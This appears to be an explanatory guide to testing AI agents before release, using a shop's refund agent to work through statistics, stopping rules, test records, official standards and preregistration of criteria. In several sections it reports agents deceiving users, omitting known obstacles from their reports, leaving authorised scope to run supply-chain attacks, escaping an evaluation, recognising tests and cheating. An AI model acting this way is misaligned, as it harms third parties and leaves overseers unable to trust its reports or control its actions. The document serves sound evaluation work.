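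Conditions other than the mix of requests matter too, such as whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages. Evaluators often test each stage separately. Suppose a task has four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, evaluators can be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, they can be that confident of the same limit for only 10 attempts.

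Even those figures hold only if the agent is no more likely to succeed at a stage in real use than it was in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the test doesn't check it. An agent that recognizes a test and behaves more cautiously would break the assumption, a possibility AISI couldn't rule out when newer models behaved well in its simulations. More runs under the same conditions can't solve this, because the agent could recognize all of them. A team has to make the tests harder to distinguish from real work, or compare the results with what the agent does once it has a few real customers.

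### Has reliability risen with capability?

If more capable agents were also more reliable, a team could upgrade its model instead of running more tests. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University examined whether reliability rises with capability. They divided reliability into four dimensions drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

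| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have similar results, steps and costs |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds after tool failures, changes in data format or rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks constraints, and how serious the breaches are |

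The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 general-assistant problems from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that earlier researchers had checked for errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the requests, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

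Their measure of consistent results shows why a pass rate isn't enough. If p̂ is the share of runs of a task that succeed, the task scores (2p̂ − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Two agents can both have a pass rate of 60% and score very differently. An agent that always passes three tasks out of five and always fails the other two scores 1, while an agent that passes each task in three runs out of five scores 0.04. The shop could have its staff handle the two kinds of request the first agent always fails, but with the second agent any request might fail. The measure rewards only consistency, so an agent that failed every run would also score 1.

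Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, even though the models became much more accurate. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and very little on GAIA. All the models still gave inconsistent results, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many agents coped well with tool failures but did worse when a request was reworded.

However, newer models matched their confidence to their success more closely and broke far fewer constraints on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide rare but serious breaches, so the score doesn't reflect the drop in broken constraints. That drop is probably the most relevant improvement for the shop, since the most common breach was a wrong charge or refund.

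The overall score also falls for reasons that the shop may not care about, such as an agent taking different steps in different runs even when every route is permitted. Most agents already scored near the maximum for coping with tool failures and format changes, so they had little room to improve there. The study covers only two benchmarks, each with one kind of scaffolding, and a language model judged the safety breaches.

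Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but argue that developers can't pursue accuracy alone, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. Their results don't prove that reliability will always lag behind capability, but they are a good reason to repeat the tests after an upgrade. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the Princeton researchers urge NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement of evaluation, not an optional expense.

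### Why must the stopping rule come first?

Suppose the shop requires 598 clean runs, and the agent makes a wrong refund on run 212. The team decides that this was bad luck and starts again without changing anything. An agent exactly at the 0.5% limit has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, so its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, in ten attempts and 64% in 20. If the team keeps restarting, the agent is certain to pass eventually, so the final 598 clean runs are no longer evidence that it meets the limit.

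Teams are tempted to blame bad luck for a failed test because it is often the real cause. As the first table shows, an agent with a failure rate of only 0.2% would fail this test 70% of the time. The team should allow for this in advance by choosing a plan that permits one or two failures. If it wants the option of up to ten attempts, it can require 1,058 clean runs in each, which keeps the total chance of passing an agent at the limit to 5%. The team can safely stop a test as soon as the agent exceeds the permitted number of failures, since the verdict can't change.

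A team that repairs the agent after a failure has a better reason to start again, but the earlier clean runs no longer count because they came from a different version. The team also needs new tasks, because a repair may work only on the requests that prompted it. *READY or Not* (2026) used a similar separation for its thresholds, choosing them on one set of cases and freezing them before measuring the results on 375 others. Even with new tasks, testing many versions gives a bad one more chances to pass, so the allowance for repeated attempts should also cover every version tested.

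Some statistical methods let a team check the results after every run and stop at any time. They work like a bet against the claim that the failure rate is at least 0.5%. In a simple version, the team starts with an imaginary $1. Each clean run multiplies its money by 1.0025, and each wrong refund multiplies it by 0.5025. If the claim is true, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. So if it does reach $20, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.5%. Being able to stop at any time requires more runs: 1,200 with no wrong refunds or 1,477 with one, compared with 598 and 947 under a fixed plan. The team also still has to choose the size of the bets beforehand.

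*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version to estimate something different, the probability that the next run will fail in a way nobody has seen before. A traditional estimate, from work on the discovery of new species, divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of runs. If three kinds had each appeared once in 600 runs, the estimate would be 0.5%. However, that is a single best guess, and a team that keeps checking it may stop when it happens to be too low. The new method calculates an upper limit that remains valid however often the team checks. On records of real coding agents, it gave tighter limits than the traditional approach. It still relies on somebody's judgment of whether two failures are of the same kind. If the shop treated every wrong refund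 as one kind of failure, it could conclude after seeing a single example that nothing new was likely to go wrong.

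## What goes into the written record, and how does it govern release?

Suppose the shop's agent makes two wrong refunds in 1,258 runs. That meets the standard only if the team agreed beforehand to allow two, and a colleague who joins next year can't check this unless someone wrote it down. A good record lets someone who wasn't there work out what the result means and why the shop acted on it.

### What does a reader need to know?

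A result applies to one version of an agent doing one kind of work, so the record should begin with the intended use, the model version, the prompt and the tools. NAAIMES also recommends that evaluators note which company served the model, because the same model's capabilities can differ materially between providers. Evaluators should state whether the model's safeguards were on, and why.

A recent cyber test shows how much such conditions matter. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with strong defences. AISI told agents to take control of the network's research systems, and GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in every completed run. Alongside this result, AISI reported that the models' safeguards were off, that no security staff watched the network, and that a faulty router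 setting gave the agents a better starting position than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

The phrase "every completed run" leaves out runs that crash. If a team starts 100 runs, and 60 succeed and 40 crash, the agent has passed 100% of completed runs but only 60% of all runs. The lower figure may be fairer if the agent caused the crashes. The record should therefore give the number of runs started, the number excluded and the reason for each exclusion.

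A reader also needs the tasks, the criteria, the graders' error rates, the limits and the reasons for them, and the treatment of cheating. The treatment of cheating alone changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11 hours to over 270. The full logs should accompany the record, and NAAIMES recommends labelling each run by purpose so that nobody mistakes a debugging run for a final one. It also recommends that evaluators report results only on tasks they didn't use to adjust the prompt or settings.

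Finally, the record needs names and dates, so a reader can check that the limits were set before the results came in and that the person who accepted a risk had the authority to do so.

### A record for the refund agent

By the time of this record, the shop has made two of the changes suggested earlier. The refund tool now blocks payment until the identity check succeeds, and the lookup tool no longer returns personal details. The managers approve the first two parts of the record before testing and add the third afterwards.

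Part 1: The test

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Refund requests by chat in English, up to 10,000 a month; refunds of up to $100 per order |
| Not covered | Phone calls, other languages, larger refunds |
| Agent | Supplier's model of October 12, 2026; shop's prompt, version 14; supplier's standard settings and safeguards |
| Tools | Identity check, order lookup, refund, handover |
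| Tasks | 1,258 different requests drawn at random from last year's chats; 300 impostor requests written by staff; one run of each |
| Known differences from real use | A language model plays the customer; no real money moves |
| Cheating | A run that uses or attempts a forbidden route fails and stays in the total; an unforeseen but permitted route can pass |
| Exclusions | Only runs in which the test system fails before the agent receives the request; a new request replaces each one |
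| Stopping rule | Complete all runs, unless the agent has already exceeded a limit |
| Retest if | The supplier changes the model, the shop changes the prompt or tools, or impostors exceed one caller in ten |
| Approved | Refunds manager and data protection officer, November 2, 2026 |

Part 2: The criteria

| Criterion | Grader and known error | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong refund, paid or attempted | Code; caught all 60 planted faults | 2 in 1,258 runs | Supports a rate below 0.5%, which keeps losses under $3,000 a month |
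| No refund to an impostor | Code; caught all 60 planted faults | 0 in 300 runs | Supports a rate below 1% of attempts; even with one impostor in ten callers, that means at most 10 wrong refunds a month |
| No personal details from the lookup tool | Code checks every field; an engineer reviews the code | None | The shop accepts a 5% chance of any disclosure in a year |
| No false statement about a refund | Model; caught 90 of 100 known cases; staff read every flagged run | 1% of requests | Staff can correct 100 cases a month |
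| No unnecessary handover | Code compares each handover with the expert label for that request | 5% of requests | Staff can absorb 500 a month |

Part 3: The results and the decision

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Runs | 1,564 started; 6 excluded and replaced because the test database did not load |
| Wrong refunds | 1 of 1,258; limit met |
| Refunds to impostors | 0 of 300; limit met |
| Personal details returned | None; limit met |
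| False statements | 19 confirmed, or about 21 (1.7%) after allowing for missed cases; limit exceeded |
| Unnecessary handovers | 41 of 1,258 (3.3%); limit met |
| Decision | Conditional deployment |
| Conditions | At most 1,000 requests a month; the payment system emails every customer the true status of the refund; staff read 100 chats a week |
| Owner and end date | Head of customer support; January 31, 2027 |
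| Approved | Refunds manager and data protection officer, November 20, 2026 |

The agent exceeded the 1% limit on false statements, but the record also gives the reason for that limit, which helps the managers decide what to do. They chose 1% because staff can correct 100 cases a month. At 1,000 requests a month, a rate of 1.7% would produce about 17 cases, and 2.5%, roughly the highest rate consistent with the test, would produce 25. Without the recorded reason, the managers would have had to either ignore the limit or refuse any launch.

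The result for impostors is probably the weakest evidence, because staff wrote those 300 requests and real fraudsters may think of tricks that the staff didn't.

### How do results become a decision?

The decision in the record is one of four from Microsoft's guidance for teams that build agents. The shop could turn these four into a rule as follows.

| State | Microsoft's description | The shop's rule |
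|---|---|---|
| Block | Safety, compliance or critical business failures prevent deployment | The lookup tool returns a personal detail, or an impostor gets a refund |
| Iterate | The agent shows promise but needs targeted improvements | The agent makes more than two wrong refunds, or misses another limit by too much for a smaller launch |
| Conditional deployment | The team can deploy the agent with documented and monitored limitations | The agent misses only the limit on false statements or handovers, and a smaller launch keeps the cases within what staff can handle |
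| Deploy | The agent meets the thresholds on every required set of tests | The agent meets every limit |

Neither of the first two states permits a launch. The shop uses them to decide who acts next. Engineers can work on a missed quality target on their own, but after a block the managers must approve the repair before testing resumes.

Conditional deployment is the easiest state to abuse, because a team under pressure can describe almost any failure as a known limitation. Microsoft considers conditional deployment legitimate if the team documents and tracks what it has accepted, and wants every known gap to have an owner and a timeline. The shop's record also requires the shop to switch the agent off if nobody renews the decision by January 31, so the exception can't become permanent through neglect.

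Microsoft's sample thresholds for a medium-risk agent that deals with customers are at least 95% on safety and compliance, 85% on core business tasks and 75% on other capabilities. Microsoft tells teams to adjust these figures to the consequences of failure, the frequency of use, the audience and the availability of human help.

The shop would be unwise to copy Microsoft's 95% threshold. If its safety tests consisted of impostors asking for personal data, an agent that gave the data to 5% of them would just pass. If impostors make 1% of the shop's 120,000 yearly requests, that failure rate would mean 60 disclosures a year, but the shop accepts only a 5% chance of even one. Microsoft's reason for the threshold is that "any safety failure is high-risk", which is hard to reconcile with allowing one test in 20 to fail.

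The guidance also treats variation of up to 5% between repeated scores as normal and recommends at least three full rounds before a team relies on an average. That is sensible for a score on tone, but it doesn't help with a limit of 0.5%, because the accepted variation is ten times the limit. More usefully, Microsoft warns that a team hasn't finished if its scores rose only because it removed difficult cases. The fixed task list and the exclusion rule in the shop's record would reveal any such removal.

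### What do official texts require?

Governments have published several documents on testing AI systems, most of them voluntary. None of those discussed below contains a number comparable to the shop's 0.5%.

| Text | Status | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft of January 2026 | Stated objectives, sound test procedures and clear reporting | Nobody |
| NAAIMES guidance | Published July 2026 | A precise definition of what is measured; records of versions, settings and logs | Nobody |
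| EU AI Act, Article 9(8) | Law, with delayed application | Tests against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | In place since 2025 | Criteria for accepting systemic risk, and valid, reproducible evaluations | Developers that sign it |
| Australian technical standard for agents | Published | Tests of constraints, tool use and success rates, with periodic review | Australian Government agencies |
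| US practices for incidents in training and evaluation | Published October 2026 | A risk assessment before a run, evaluation or deployment | Nobody |

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents AI 800-2 as a set of preliminary practices for technical staff who test models and agents. NIST took comments until March 31, 2026, and NAAIMES was still citing the draft in July. NAAIMES adds many details but leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope, so an evaluator could follow all of its advice without stating what result would be good enough.

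In August, NIST released another draft, AI 200-2, which is closer to what the shop needs. The draft sets out a four-stage method for building tests from an organisation's own objectives, as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before putting it on the market or into service, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider defined beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. The provider chooses the thresholds. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates. An ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the shop would be following the article by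 choice.

The EU code covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers that sign it commit to setting and justifying criteria for acceptable systemic risk, and to proceeding only if they judge a model's risks acceptable. NAAIMES notes that the code also requires evaluations to show external validity, which means that their results hold under real conditions. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's own duties for these models are mandatory. Like the Act, the code requires a company to state its criteria but lets it decide how much risk to accept.

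According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the October 2026 practices from NIST and two US security agencies advise organisations to assess the risks before they start training, testing or deploying an agent, and to start or resume only when leaders are satisfied. "Satisfied" has the same weakness as "sufficiently" in OpenAI's framework, because it doesn't set a standard for leaders to apply.

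These practices do usefully define an incident as a significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the operator's rules or controls, such as an unauthorised financial transaction. However, the definition excludes actions that an attacker tricks the agent into taking, because those count as instructed. The shop should include such cases in its own record, because a refund to an impostor costs $60 whoever prompted it. The NIST centre that helped write the practices, CAISSI, was formerly called CAISI, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* notes.

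### Did GPT-6.1 Astra miss a public standard?

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

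Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in another respect, showing less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. The shop faces a similar trade-off between wrong refunds and unnecessary handovers, so its record has a separate limit for each.

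OpenAI had made parts of its standard public. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the previous model, lists tests of whether a model respects warnings, deceives users about code, or admits that a search tool is broken. But press accounts of the decision on GPT-6.1 give no scores, number of runs or pass mark, so a reader can't tell whether the model missed it by one failure in 1,000 runs or one in ten.

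OpenAI was more open about cyber capability. It published the definition of its Critical threshold, concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached it, and described the evidence. For example, it reported that the model had combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. Outsiders could compare that evidence with the definition, but they couldn't do the same for deception or scope, the two grounds on which OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1.

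According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the deceptive behaviour, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use further training to reward the right behaviour. On November 17, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next release. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on that card, reproduces OpenAI's summary in full. GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work.

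That sounds close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. Perhaps the decline was smaller this time, OpenAI considered omissions less serious than false statements, or it lowered its standard. The public evidence fits all three explanations. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing its limit and both models' scores.

OpenAI deserves some credit for withholding a nearly finished product and for disclosing the later decline itself. Withholding a product at that stage is expensive, so the bar evidently had some influence on the decision. thezvi is less reassured by the similar scores. He expects tests to become more misleading as models advance, so on his view a model that only matches its predecessor's scores is doing worse. The card partly supports him, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

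### What does AISI's 29.2% settle?

On the day OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 decision, AISI published a test of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. AISI had run the test before that model's release, in response to incidents like its own in July. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that AISI gave the model hard cyber challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Other models simulated the results of every tool call, so the agent couldn't reach a real network.

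AISI counted how often each model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. Such an attack puts malicious code into software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results, which AISI obtained with the model's cyber classifiers (its misuse filters) switched off. OpenAI had run its own test of whether a model would leave its authorised scope when a task was difficult or impossible, and that test ranked the models in the opposite order, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

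| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | Not reported | 48% | 0% |

Both results could be accurate, because the tests used different situations and counted different acts. Completing a supply-chain attack takes skill as well as willingness, so a more capable model will finish more of the attacks it starts. But skill can't explain everything, because AISI also saw various attack activities at a higher rate in GPT-6 Astra. AISI ran fewer tests of GPT-5.5, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, so that model's 0% is less certain than it looks. If AISI had done only 40 runs, for instance, a model that completes attacks 3% of the time would have had about a 30% chance of completing none.

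Whether a run passes also depends on the criteria. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A team could give the model credit for asking or fail it for acting on such a vague answer. The shop would have to decide, for example, whether "do what you think is best" from a colleague authorises a $140 refund.

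The model's conduct was bad under most reasonable criteria. AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but the model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Eastern Eye reports that the model sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

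But 29.2% is not a release decision. A developer would first have to estimate how often such attacks would happen in real use, then compare that with a limit. Suppose that customers give a model 100 million tasks a year, that one task in 10,000 resembles AISI's scenario, and that safeguards stop 99% of the attacks. All three figures are invented. The expected number of attacks a year would be:

GPT-6 Astra: 100,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.292 × 0.01 ≈ 29

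GPT-5.6 Sol: 100,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.063 × 0.01 ≈ 6

Only a limit between 6 and 29 attacks a year would allow GPT-5.6 Sol but rule out GPT-6 Astra. A limit of 50 would allow both models, while a limit of one would rule out both, and OpenAI would also have to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol. The result also depends heavily on the safeguards. If they stopped 99.9% of attacks, GPT-6 Astra would cause about three a year.

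AISI's test couldn't provide the missing figures because it ran with the classifiers off and used scenarios chosen to provoke bad conduct. AISI says the test's main limitation is that the model may have recognised the simulation, and it concludes only that the model could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

The system card of September 3 has a section on AISI's evaluation, so OpenAI knew of it when it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI still judged the model less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. That may be true, but the release depended on safeguards to contain what AISI had found. The record for such a release should give the rate of attacks with the safeguards on, the highest rate the company would accept, and the name of whoever approved it.

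### Should a team publish its criteria?

Publishing the standard would let outsiders check decisions like these and notice if a company relaxed a limit. The usual objection is that developers would tune their agents to it. Max Fenkell, head of policy at the evaluation company Scale AI, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test rather than the skill. When Scale built a 600-question chemistry test with CAISSI, it withheld the questions for that reason.

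This objection applies to tasks much more than to criteria. A supplier that trains its agent to verify identity before every refund, because the shop published that rule, has taught it what the shop wants. Training the agent on the shop's 1,258 test requests may teach it only how to handle those requests. A team can therefore publish the rules and limits but keep the tasks private. NIST has adopted a similar arrangement in a testing programme it launched in July 2026. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* explains that the programme evaluates every model with common metrics and scoring, using data that the model's developers can't see.

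Developers can still tune an agent to a published criterion in unhelpful ways. If the shop published only its limit on wrong refunds, a supplier could meet it with an agent that handed over every difficult claim. Publishing the limit on handovers as well would remove most of the incentive to do this.

Private tasks don't solve the problem if the developer trains on very similar ones. OpenAI based its scope test on the July attack in which its own agents left a cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A score of 0% would mean less if the model's training had included similar situations. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated the system card to clarify which tests it had built after training and how a similar test related to training. It added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

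Keeping tasks private also prevents outsiders from finding faults in them. OpenAI's audit found that many coding tasks were broken, and independent auditors could check that finding only because the tasks were available. A team that keeps its tasks private should let an outside reviewer read them.

The shop also has to keep some of its criteria from fraudsters, who could use them. It can safely tell customers that the agent always checks identity and never refunds more than $100. But if it published the daily total at which it pauses refunds, a fraudster could stay just below it. The shop can show that figure to an auditor without making it public. OpenAI could have published the main result behind its decision on GPT-6.1, including its limit on scope breaches, the number of runs and the model's failure rate, without revealing any of the tasks.

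## Can the standard be settled before anyone has seen the agent run?

Publishing criteria discourages a team from lowering its standard, but may also discourage it from correcting a bad one. Most first versions of a standard probably need correction, because people find it hard to describe a good run before they have seen any.

### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this problem while testing a tool that helps developers write graders. The researchers asked nine people who build products on language models to judge a model's work on 100 tweets. The model had to pick out up to three well-known entities in each tweet, such as people or companies, and describe each in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to choose criteria, mark outputs as good or bad, and see how well the tool's automatic checks matched their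 marks.

Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two of them first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of these two also admitted to failing outputs just to stay consistent with earlier marks.

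People need criteria to judge outputs, but they discover those criteria by judging outputs. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely beforehand. They also doubt that more time would help, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw.

That is a broad conclusion to draw from nine people in one short session. Most of them worked on a task the researchers had chosen, and none was deciding whether to release anything. A manager who has handled refunds for ten years has already seen most of the ways a refund can go wrong.

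However, later studies of people at work found much the same. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying the system informally and noting what felt wrong. Fourteen based their criteria on material such as user feedback and their own observations. Most of those trying to turn these habits into a repeatable system hadn't got as far as they wanted.

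*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The team introduced, revised and retired criteria throughout. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 people with experience of model graders, participants also discovered criteria piece by piece. One asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" Shankar worked on both this study and the original one, so the two aren't fully independent.

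The products in these studies often had to be useful, engaging or well written, and such qualities are hard to define in advance. But a refund agent's main rules come from company policy, which existed before the agent did. One of van der Maden's interviewees first listed the events that must not happen, then turned them into requirements and wrote a test for each. Even firm rules can be incomplete, however. CAISI rewrote its instructions for cyber tests only after it saw from its logs which rules were missing or too broad.

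### Does looking at runs produce better criteria?

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that drift reflects learning and not only people's changing moods, so a team has reason not to ignore it. The paper's system writes a rubric for a spreadsheet task, compares it with agents' attempts, and revises criteria that miss errors or penalise valid work.

They illustrate this with a request to add a column of totals. One agent enters formulas and another pastes in the same numbers. Both get full marks under a rubric that checks only the numbers, although the pasted totals won't update when someone edits the sheet. Comparing the two attempts makes the missing criterion obvious.

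In tests on 259 tasks, these rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from the task and the original spreadsheet alone. But the system was also given the differences between the correct spreadsheet and the original, so the attempts may not explain the whole improvement.

Looking at runs can also make a standard worse. In one experiment, researchers revised rubrics after comparing attempts by three models. AI reviewers examined 19 of the revisions and judged 11 to be improvements, four neutral and four harmful. In one kind of harmful revision, the rubric came to accept a mistake that all three models had made. A team that sees the same error in every run can easily start to treat it as normal.

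### The case for fixing the criteria first

Even if a team commits to a threshold, it can turn almost any failure into a pass by changing its criteria after seeing the results. In the earlier example, the agent passed 184 of 200 runs, short of the 95% threshold. Among the 16 failures, the team finds four handovers of claims just under $100, three messages that said "about $60", and two runs in which the database was slow. It could make a reasonable case for counting each of these groups as passes.

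Three choices of this kind give eight possible standards, with pass rates from 92% under the strictest to 96.5% under the most lenient. Three of the eight reach 95%, and the team needs to find only one of them. It can settle on one without anyone being dishonest, because a team whose agent had passed would never have reopened these questions.

Researchers who study people faced the same problem and responded with preregistration, which means publicly recording hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before collecting data. A large project in 2015 repeated published psychology studies and got statistically significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals.

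Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that researchers should now preregister behavioural experiments on agents. To show how much their choices matter, she ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull a later estimate towards it. The results ranged from strong anchoring to its reverse depending on the model, prompt and other settings, so a researcher could have published either result.

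Critics reply that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone can repeat it. Vaccaro thinks the low cost makes the problem worse, since researchers can try hundreds of versions and report only one. Her answer is weaker for researchers who run the experiment privately and register it afterwards. Her template asks them to disclose pilot tests, but she admits they can lie.

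### Has anyone tried it on AI?

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register their full procedure and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. This makes private rehearsal less useful, because researchers can't tune the procedure to a model that isn't available yet.

To test the idea, the researchers looked for settings that produced false findings. In one task, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of peer reviews from 2020. Language models were not widely available then, so the researchers presumed that people had written all the reviews. They counted a setting as producing a false finding if a model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI. When a setting produced a false finding on one model, it failed to do so on the next model 73.9% of the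 time. On a second task, which compared people's calorie intake on two days, the figure was 72.7%.

The researchers also preregistered their own study, in March 2026. On the first suitable model released after that, six of the seven settings that had produced a false finding on the previous model no longer did. The sample is small, and about a quarter of the false findings in the larger comparison did carry over. The study also concerned research claims, not decisions to release an agent. A shop can't wait for the next model to run its test, because it needs to know about the model it plans to use. It can get similar protection by testing the agent on requests that nobody on the team has seen.

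Preregistration is still optional in most AI work. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require it, and that researchers in other fields recommend it despite finding that it adds stress and lengthens projects. Some reporting standards now cover it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, gives full credit only if developers state what scores would show and whether they decided this before or after the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a question about whether evaluators published a dated plan before they built the test.

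### Explore, freeze, test, amend

The two sides are mostly talking about different stages of the work. Criteria drift is a reason to look at some runs before settling the criteria. A team can do that and still preregister, as long as it settles the criteria before starting a separate set of runs that count.

The shop would begin with a pilot. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Staff would read every run and change the criteria as often as they liked. They should include some older or weaker agents because, as Hasanbeig and colleagues point out, a rubric's faults are hard to see when every attempt is strong. The pilot runs would not count towards the result.

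Next, the shop would freeze the criteria, limits and graders, including the grading model and its prompt. Hasanbeig and colleagues store each finished rubric with a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone edits the rubric. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitates a hidden change in grading by telling the same model to choose the lower of two scores in borderline cases. Such a change could lower an agent's scores even though the agent hadn't changed. To detect this, the shop can regrade a fixed set of old runs from time to time, since any change in those verdicts must come from the grader.

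The shop would then test the agent on fresh requests. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which evaluates a writing system, follows this separation strictly. It treated all earlier cases as diagnostic, limited how often the system could be modified, and kept every failed attempt. Once the formal test data had been seen, it could not be used to tune a later version and then be presented as independent evidence.

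Criteria can still change after they are frozen, but each change needs a log entry with its date, reason and effect. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a preregistered study of prediction models, logged 147 amendments, recorded how each one had been verified, and kept every negative result. Readers can judge each logged change for themselves, so a long log isn't necessarily a bad sign.

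### A refund that no rule prohibited

Suppose the shop rewrites the agent's prompt to reduce false statements. The changed agent needs a new test, so the shop freezes the criteria from its first record, including the limit of two wrong refunds in 1,258 runs. It then runs the agent on 1,258 new requests and grades all the runs at the end.

The grader reports four wrong refunds, which is more than the limit allows. Staff read the four runs and find that three of the refunds were correct. The shop had split those orders into two parcels with separate numbers, and the grader counted a refund on the second parcel as a refund on someone else's order. An engineer fixes the query and regrades all 1,258 runs, which leaves one wrong refund.

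Staff also read a sample of the passing runs. In one, a customer asks for a $40 refund for a broken toaster. The agent verifies her identity, looks up the order and pays. But the shop had refunded the same toaster two weeks earlier. The two payments total $80, below the $100 limit per order, so the agent has broken no rule. Staff search the other runs and find four more repeat refunds. The refunds manager decides that all five are wrong.

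| Version of the criteria | Reason for the change | Wrong refunds | Pass rate on this criterion | Limit of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As frozen | – | 4 | 99.68% | Missed |
| Grader repaired | It misread split orders | 1 | 99.92% | Met |
| Grader repaired and repeat refunds forbidden | The shop loses money by paying twice | 6 | 99.52% | Missed |

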